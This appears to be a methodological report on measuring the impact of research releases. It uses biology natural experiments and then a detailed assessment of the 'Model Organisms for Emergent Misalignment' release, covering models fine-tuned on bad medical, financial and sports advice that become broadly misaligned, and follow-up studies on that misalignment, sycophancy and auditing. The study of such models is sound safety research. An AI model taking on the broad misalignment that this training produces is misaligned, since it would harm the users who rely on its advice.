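These estimates depend on guesses about what people would have done otherwise. Biology has better evidence, from cases where materials became easier to obtain for reasons that had little to do with their quality.

Biological resource centres store materials such as cell lines, check their identity and supply them to researchers. *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studied three collections that moved into the largest of these centres, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC). Two moved in the early 1980s because of funding problems at the institutes that kept them. The third began to move in 1994, when the scientist behind it changed jobs.

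Furman and Stern tracked citations to 108 of the articles that first described these materials and to 108 control articles, each usually the most similar article in the same journal and year. They used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that a cell-line article goes from 10 citations a year to 12 after the move, while its control falls from 8 to 6. Without the move, the cell-line article would presumably also have lost a quarter of its citations and fallen to 7.5. The estimated effect is 12 ÷ 7.5 = 1.6, an increase of 60%.

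In the real data, moving to ATCC raised citations by between 57% and 135%, depending on the statistical model. The estimate was 125% when Furman and Stern compared each article with its own past, and 68% when they also allowed the cell-line articles to have a time trend of their own. (These figures come from the June 2010 draft of a paper published in 2011.)

The study also shows that a simple comparison can mislead. In one model, the cell-line articles had 112% more citations than their controls regardless of the move, and the move added a little over 70%. Someone who compared only the years after the move would have found about 3.6 times as many citations (2.12 × 1.7) and might have credited ATCC with the whole difference, though most of it existed because the collections already contained important materials.

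The estimate could be too high if citations were already rising before the move. Furman and Stern found no clear upward trend in the previous nine years, apart from a slight and noisy rise near the end. The estimate could also be too high if researchers had switched to the materials at ATCC from other materials. Furman and Stern tested this with related articles by the teams behind those materials, which should have lost citations if researchers were switching. These articles gained citations instead. This is some evidence against switching between one team's materials, but researchers could still have switched from other teams' materials.

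All but six of the 108 articles belong to the two collections that moved in the early 1980s, so other changes in tumour research at that time could have affected the result. The materials were also publicly available before they moved, so the study measures the benefit of better checking, storage and distribution, not the benefit of releasing something previously secret. If the two underfunded collections would otherwise have closed, the benefit was probably larger than the estimate.

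### Mice that became easier to get

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) studied a sharper change in access. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice have an added gene that makes them prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox mice have genes that researchers can turn off in particular tissues. DuPont required academics to report progress every year, restricted sharing, and claimed a share of revenue from any later product.

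The US National Institutes of Health negotiated an end to these terms for academic research, in July 1998 for Cre-lox mice and a year later for Onco mice. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, could then distribute both kinds under a simple licence. It had already been supplying Onco mice in defiance of DuPont, so access to Cre-lox mice changed more.

The team compared citations to 130 articles that had introduced Cre-lox or Onco mice with citations to 2,041 articles about mice whose availability hadn't changed. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco articles rose by 30% relative to the comparison group (47% for Cre-lox and 27% for Onco). The effect grew from 22% in the first three years after a transition period to 43% later.

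Much of the increase came from authors, institutions, keywords and journals that had never appeared among an article's citations before. The table shows the changes for these separately from the changes for those that had already appeared.

| Citations counted by | New to the article | Already among its citations |
|---|---|---|
| Last author (usually the senior scientist) | +38% | +13% |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
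| Keyword | +26% | −8% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

All the figures for newcomers are statistically significant, but in the last column only the one for journals is significant at the 5% level. New keywords are a sign that research is going in new directions. A chart of articles from 1992–94 in an American Economic Association summary shows that new keywords became rarer with age for most mice, but more common again for Cre-lox and Onco mice once access improved. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) adds that openness didn't reduce the creation of new engineered mice, as someone who thinks inventors need strong patents might have feared it would.

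The agreements came after years of complaints from researchers, so interest in these mice might have been rising anyway. The team found no significant rise before the agreements, but the yearly estimates are imprecise because they are based on only 28 Cre-lox articles and 102 Onco articles. *Économie de la science*, a set of lecture slides by Aghion (2016), reports a version that gives the affected articles their own time trend. In that version, the immediate effect falls to about 15% and is only weakly significant, but it then grows by about 5% a year.

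Some researchers had also been sharing mice informally, against their universities' advice. If they were reluctant to admit this in print, part of the increase could come from people starting to acknowledge existing use.

Switching is a bigger problem when the question is whether the total amount of research grew. If all the extra citations came from people who would otherwise have used one of the comparison mice, the comparison articles would have lost only about 1% of their citations, because they received about 41,000 a year and the 130 articles gained roughly 500. The study would therefore have found nearly the same 30% increase even if no additional research had taken place. The new keywords suggest that the research at least changed direction.

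### What carries over to AI releases

The percentages from biology don't transfer to AI. Making a new line of engineered mice took at least 18 months of laboratory work, while making a small AI model organism may take days, so access to an existing one matters less in AI. Furman and Stern could also rely on citations more than someone assessing AI releases can, because biology papers are short and mostly cite work they build on directly. Many AI papers cite a model without using it, so a similar study of AI releases would need to count substantive uses.

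The timescales also differ. The effect of moving to ATCC grew from about 40% just after the move to over 125% ten years later, but few AI models stay in use that long.

The biology studies suggest that an assessor could count newcomers. If openness matters mainly because it lets them in, a valuable AI release should attract teams that had never worked on the topic. The ATCC result also suggests that maintaining an existing release can be worth paying for. Furman and Stern assumed that depositing a material cost $10,000 and estimated that each extra citation cost about $240 to $1,030, compared with almost $2,900 for a citation from funding new research. This is a rough calculation, and an extra citation of old work may be worth less than a new discovery. But a funder of AI safety could reasonably ask whether repairing a popular benchmark would do more good than paying for a new one.

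Several kinds of event could serve as natural experiments for AI releases:

| Event | Comparison | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation suite imports a whole collection of benchmarks at once | Similar benchmarks outside the collection | Some new users only run the suite's defaults |
| A company relaxes the licence on all its models | Other companies' models of the same age | The company may promote its models at the same time |
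| A software update breaks some benchmarks' code | Benchmarks that kept working | Makers of fragile code may differ in other ways |
| Papers with Code shuts down | Releases that people could easily find elsewhere | Better-known releases have more links elsewhere |

The software update is appealing because its timing is unrelated to any benchmark's quality. An analyst could check whether use of the six benchmarks affected by OpenAI's change to its Python library fell afterwards, relative to the 15 others that used the library. But only benchmarks released before the update have earlier use to compare against, so the sample would be tiny and the analysis could detect only a very large effect.

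Bulk imports are more promising if the suite's maintainers took the whole collection rather than selecting benchmarks that were already becoming popular. In all these cases, the analyst should also track the total number of papers on the topic to see whether research increased or only moved from one artifact to another.

### Value that leaves few traces

Some releases are more valuable than their reuse counts suggest. This argument is easy to misuse because it can defend any release that nobody used. The assessor should write down where evidence of hidden value should appear, look there, and give no credit for it if the search finds nothing.

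The weights of the original Sleeper Agents models were withheld, so they have no public downloads, but other teams built copies of the models. ResearchTwin's quality score is zero for anything that isn't public, so its index would give the original models no credit. For withheld weights, the assessor should search for attempts to rebuild the model. For gated weights, which people have to request, the makers can report how many requests they received and approved, and the assessor can then look for papers by the approved users.

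Restricted access can also make independent use look like collaboration. Before the 1998 agreement, scientists who had made Cre-lox mice often asked for co-authorship in exchange for a mouse. A paper written on those terms would not count as independent, even if the supplier had contributed nothing but the mouse. If an AI paper lists one of the release's makers as an author, its contribution statement may show whether that person only provided access.

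Companies may use a benchmark or an evaluation suite privately before every launch. Their downloads are a poor measure of this use, because one internal copy can serve hundreds of employees. The assessor should first check system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, then look for bug reports and code contributions from employees' GitHub accounts. A letter from the company can help if it gives the version, the dates and a decision that would have been different without the artifact. General praise is very weak evidence because it is easy to give.

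Other teams may take an idea from the paper and write their own code, so the assessor should count the coders' notes on reused methods. If three of the 100 sampled papers have such a note, the estimate for all 400 is 12, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 34. Searching GitHub for unusual settings or exact prompts from the paper may reveal more cases. Later teams often cite a reimplementation instead of the original, so the assessor should check those citations too.

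Finally, a release may settle a question so well that nobody needs to return to it. Its uses would rise quickly and then stop, but the same would happen to an artifact people tried and found useless. To distinguish the two, the assessor should check whether later papers and course materials state the answer as known, and whether teams dropped the approach that did worse.

Work that people decided not to do leaves no papers, so the assessor may have to ask researchers about it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of priorities on SAEs, but most teams don't publish such decisions. The assessor can also plot the number of papers on the losing approach before and after the release, and do the same for similar approaches. If papers on the losing approach keep appearing at the old rate, the release probably didn't settle the question for the people working on that approach.

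## A full assessment of the emergent misalignment models

In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Mia Taylor, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, along with misaligned models and their training data. The release suits a complete assessment because people can load its models, train new ones on its data, or copy its training recipe, and usage signals cover these three kinds of use very unevenly.

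### The finding and the release

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model picks up from training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and reported it in 2025. They trained models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the models then behaved badly on general prompts too, and that the effect was clearest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The second control suggests that the context of the insecure code matters as well as the code itself.

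In the usual test, a model answers eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 50 times each. A judge model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes nonsense.

Models trained on insecure code were hard to study because they often produced nonsense. Turner and colleagues instead trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They reported that 99% of these models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. They also reported emergent misalignment in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had needed 32 billion.

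They also made the change to the model much smaller. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's weight matrix *W* fixed and learns an addition to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *sBA*,

where *s* is a fixed scaling factor, *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. The number *r* is the rank. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, ordinary training adjusts 25 million numbers, a rank-32 adapter has 320,000, and a rank-1 adapter has 10,000. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter, which gives researchers very little to search through when they look for the cause. They also reported a phase transition, a short stretch of training in which the adapter's direction turns sharply and the misbehaviour appears.

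### What the hosts count

| Signal | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Models on the release's Hugging Face page | 22 June 2026 | 38 |
| Datasets on the same page | 22 June 2026 | None public |
| Numbers beside the ten models listed first | 22 June 2026 | 6, 5 and 3, without a label; none beside the other seven |
| Numbers beside the other 28 models | – | Not counted |
| GitHub stars and forks | – | Not counted |
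| Citations | – | Not counted |
| Copies of the training data | – | No public counter |

The figure of 38 seems to cover more than the original release. The first ten models listed on the Model Organisms for EM page date from September 2025, three months after the paper, and each is labelled either "general" or "narrow". They probably belong to a later study by Soligo, Turner and colleagues on why broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment.

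The three numbers are probably downloads over the past month, though they could be likes. All three appear next to steering vectors, and none of the six LoRA adapters on the list has a number. The adapters may have had no downloads that month, or Hugging Face's counting rule may have missed their downloads, so their counts are unknown.

Reuse of the training data is even harder to count. Turner and colleagues put a password on the data to deter scraping and keep harmful advice out of other models' training data. This precaution is sensible, but it removes most of the usual signs of reuse. There is no dataset page with a download count. A fork of the code repository may contain the locked file but doesn't show whether anyone opened it. People who respect the password don't upload their own copies, so an assessor can't find them that way.

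For example, a Hugging Face user called cds-jb trained a Qwen3-14B adapter on the medical advice and published it as *em-bad_medical-broad*. On the adapter's page, cds-jb names the release as the source of the data but refers readers to the original makers for the file. Because the adapter's base model is Qwen3-14B, the link between models leads to Qwen and not to anything by Turner and colleagues.

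This adapter had 138 downloads in the month before 30 July 2026. Its companion, *em-bad_medical-narrow*, had 140, according to an undated page. The two are a matched pair for testing auditing methods, and anyone comparing them has to load both. The 278 downloads should therefore not be counted as 278 users, because the nearly equal counts may come from the same people or from a few scripts that fetch the pair repeatedly.

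### Nineteen later papers

The sample is 19 papers from 2025 and 2026 about emergent misalignment or model organisms. It isn't random, so its proportions don't apply to everything that cites the release, and a confidence interval would be meaningless.

Two of the papers ran the released weights. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used messages in which a user offers a model two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says a coin flip will decide between them. Each message stops just before the result, and Nguyen measured the probabilities the model assigned to heads and tails. A neutral predictor would give each side 50%, but most chat models gave a higher probability to the side that led to the harmless task.

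The misaligned adapters weakened or reversed the preference for the harmless task. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favour that task, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.14 with the sports adapter and −0.17 with the finance adapter. Scores for the Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters stayed positive, and the larger model's score changed least. Without the release, Nguyen would still have the main result about ordinary chat models, but not the evidence that narrow training can shift the preference. Nguyen also warns that comparing the release's rank-1 and rank-32 adapters doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because they also differ in their scaling and in which parts of the model they change.

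Minder and colleagues' *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used six of the released models, three based on Llama 3.1 8B and three on Qwen2.5 7B. They are among the 33 model organisms whose training left readable traces in their activations on unrelated text.

Seven papers trained new models on the data:

- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) applied the release's rank-32 recipe to four models whose original training data differed in what it said about AI, to compare how they responded to the bad advice.
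- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combined the three advice datasets into 18,447 conversations and rewrote the answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. The aim was to find out whether a model could pick up the style without the misalignment.
- *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) copied the release's settings "for direct comparability". It lists only 1,247 harmful medical examples, though cds-jb counted 7,049 rows in the release's file, so the two models didn't have the same training.
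- *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models as test subjects for activation oracles.
- Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested which prompts bring out the misbehaviour, and released their own models.
- Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternated between bad and good advice to see whether the effect is reversible.
- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the same internal components in models trained on each of the three topics.

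The table gives the main class of each of these nine uses. Training a new model on the data counts as retraining, even if the data is unchanged.

| Study | What it used | Main class | Author shared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | Weights | Run unchanged | No |
| Minder and colleagues | Weights | Audited for faults | Yes, Nanda |
| Li and colleagues | Data | Modified or retrained | No |
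| Rao and colleagues | Data | Audited for faults | No |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Data | Modified or retrained | No |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Data | Modified or retrained | Not checked |
| *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* | Data | Modified or retrained | Not checked |
| *Activation Oracles* | Data | Modified or retrained | Not checked |
| *Semantic Containment* | Data, in a doubtful amount | Modified or retrained | Not checked |

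One of the other ten papers, by Wang and colleagues, cites the release in its review of what makers of model organisms measure, but doesn't run it. Another, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), trains models on wrong advice about cars, careers and education, which the release doesn't cover.

The remaining eight are unresolved. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) is the hardest case. Africa and Mani tested seven training methods that push a model to agree with itself, using 108 model organisms with four kinds of fault. The methods mostly reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. To create the emergent misalignment, they followed Betley and Turner, and they gave "risky financial advice" as an example of their data. This could be the release's file or their own version of it. If it is the release's, the paper is a substantive use, though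 only one of the four faults depends on the release.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raises the same question, since its team trained Llama 3.3 70B on "risky financial data". *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) takes its training settings from the release. That alone would count only as reusing the method. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) cites the release and may not use it in any other way.

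The other four papers study emergent misalignment more generally: *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026); *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026); *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026); and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Writing to the eight teams would probably settle most of these cases within a week. Until then, the number of substantive uses in the sample is known only to be between nine and 17.

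### Does the effect survive retraining?

Everyone who trains a new model on the data repeats part of the original experiment and could get a different result, so reuse of the data is unusually good evidence about whether the training reliably produces misalignment. Loading a finished model doesn't test this, because the model is already misaligned.

| Study | Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
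|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | Medical | 26.8% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | Finance | 34.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Qwen2.5-3B | Sports | 27.3% |
| cds-jb | Qwen3-14B | Medical | 23.8% |
| *Activation Oracles* | Qwen3-8B | Finance, half replaced by ordinary chat | 18% |
| *Activation Oracles* | Five other combinations of model and topic | Same mixture | Negligible |

The rates can only be compared roughly, because Haseeb and Tahir asked 168 questions and required a coherence score of at least 70, while cds-jb used the standard eight questions and a threshold of 50. But cds-jb's model gave no misaligned answers to these eight questions before training, so a harsh judge is unlikely to explain the increase.

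The last two rows show a problem with repairing the models. *Activation Oracles* mixed in ordinary chat to reduce the readable traces that Minder and colleagues had found, but this also removed nearly all the broad misalignment in five of the six models. A user may therefore have to choose between a misaligned model whose traces are too easy to read and a more natural model that is hardly misaligned.

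Other studies have found much weaker effects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters. It also found that models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time after training on insecure code.

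Differences in the data could partly explain this disagreement. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content in different formats, for example by turning a medical question and its bad answer into a coding task. Training on the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the advice versions. The release's three advice datasets may therefore work well partly because they look like the test questions.

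Li and colleagues' main result is consistent with this. For each test prompt, they calculated its distance from the training data inside the original model,

*d* = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*),

where *h* is the activation for the prompt, *c* is the average activation for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and how evil the trained model's answers were averaged −0.73. Misalignment was strongest on prompts that resembled the training data and faded with distance. The effect is still broad, but it isn't a complete change of character. (The judge's scores correlated at only about 0.6 with human ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

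The three datasets also resemble each other. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different topics become misaligned along nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this for medical and financial advice, finding a cosine similarity of 0.77 between the two directions in one model, but the similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

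Haseeb and Tahir ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three topics. If each top five had been random, we would expect about 0.001 heads in all three (368 × (5/368)³), so the overlap isn't luck. When they replaced each model's top five with the original model's versions, misalignment in the finance model fell from 50.7% to 12.5%, though on only nine questions. But the three topics share a format and a style of answer, so the heads could be specific to bad advice. Repeating the test on insecure code would help settle this.

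Rao and colleagues are the most critical. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had hardly any effect. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues take this as evidence that emergent misalignment is brittle. However, they had generated the good answers themselves with GPT-4o, so the length mismatch was a fault in the data they added, not in the released data.

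Their other result is more relevant to the release. Like Turner and colleagues, they saw the adapter's direction turn sharply in the first round of training. They saw no such turn in the later rounds, even though the model's behaviour changed again. The turn may therefore accompany the first round of training rather than misalignment itself. This result comes from one model and one dataset.

Turner and colleagues measured how often their models misbehaved, and used the coherence score to measure part of how well the models could still hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues' review does not credit them with testing general knowledge, the naturalness of written reasoning or traces in the activations. The misalignment rate is also a coarse measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that a low rate can hide a large change in one kind of behaviour, and that models with similar rates can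 misbehave in quite different ways, so two studies that both report "25% misaligned" may have studied different problems.

### Substitutes and independence

OpenAI built very similar data in the same month. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), its researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Like Turner and colleagues, they found that bad advice caused more misalignment than insecure code. This was true of all the wrong advice, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

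*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* shows that research could proceed without the release. Its data probably came from OpenAI, since its three topics match three of OpenAI's eight. After training on this data, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time, though the judge and threshold were different.

Training also takes little compute. Haseeb and Tahir needed fewer than 400 training steps for each model, so a team that wanted the weights could have made its own from similar data. Suppose switching to another dataset would have taken each of the seven retraining teams one working day, and the two teams that used the weights would have needed three days each to train their own. The release then saved these nine teams 13 days of work (7 × 1 + 2 × 3). The days per team are guesses, but even five times the total would be only about three months of work.

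Its larger contribution may be giving people the same data and settings to use. *Semantic Containment* and cds-jb both adopted them to make their results comparable with published ones. If seven teams had each written their own bad advice, nobody could have told whether their results differed because of the models or the advice. Teams could have shared OpenAI's data instead, so the release deserves only part of the credit.

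Four of the nine uses appear to be independent. Li and colleagues work at the University of Chicago, Haseeb and Tahir at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and Rao's team at the University of Maryland and Carnegie Mellon. Nguyen did the work during a research fellowship whose supervisors still need checking. All four uses rely on the release's datasets, however, so they aren't four independent tests of emergent misalignment in general.

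### The verdict

The confidence figures are judgements, not calculations. The fifth claim has two rows because a result can hold up without changing anyone's work.

| Claim | Verdict | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody obtained it | Yes | Over 99% | Nothing plausible |
| Somebody ran it | Yes, two teams ran the weights and seven trained on the data | 99% | Both weight users turn out to have trained their own adapters, and the seven used other data |
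| Somebody used it in a study | Yes, in at least nine of 19 papers, four of them apparently independent | 98% | Corrections to most of the nine papers |
| The study's result depends on it | Yes for Rao and colleagues and for Haseeb and Tahir, and partly for most of the others | 90% | Both teams reach the same results without the release's data |
| The result held up | Yes for broad misbehaviour after training on bad advice; doubtful for the phase transition | 90% for the first part | Several teams use the unchanged data and settings, with repeated runs, and find rates near the original model's |
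| It changed what others believe or do | Probably, by giving people a common dataset and recipe | 70% | Most of the retraining teams say they would have used OpenAI's data with no loss |

The evidence is strongest for the data and weakest on what would have happened without the release. If OpenAI's data had not existed, an assessor could reasonably raise the last figure to about 85%. The weights alone would rate lower, since only two of the nine teams used them and both could have trained replacements.

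A second coder should also sort the papers, especially the eight unresolved ones. A citation count would allow random sampling, and counts for the original insecure-code release at the same age would allow a comparison. Both releases benefited from the attention to Betley and colleagues' discovery, which *Nature* published in 2026.

### A one-page reporting template

| Item | What to write |
|---|---|
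| Release | Name, makers, version, date and parts: code, data, weights |
| Value in question | Useful artifact, true finding or promising method |
| Assessor | Name, date and any connection to the makers |
| Counts | Every signal with its date and the host's counting rule. Write "not counted" where there is no figure, and zero only where the counter works |
| Gaps in the counts | Passwords, access requests, copies, automated jobs, parts without a counter |
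| Search | Indexes, search terms and date |
| Sample | Number of papers, out of how many, and whether the draw was random |
| Classes | Number in each of the six classes, plus unresolved |
| Coders | Number of coders, and kappa before discussion |
| Independence | Independent uses, separate groups, uses with the makers' help, and cases not checked |
| Variety | Number of different checkpoints, datasets and recipes behind the results |
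| Validity | What the makers measured, what they left out, and the faults later users found |
| Comparison | Uses of similar releases at the same age, with the median |
| Substitutes | What existed at the time, and the days needed to switch or rebuild |
| Verdict | For each of the five claims: yes, no or partly; confidence; what would change it |
| Period covered | The dates for which the verdict holds, and when to check again |
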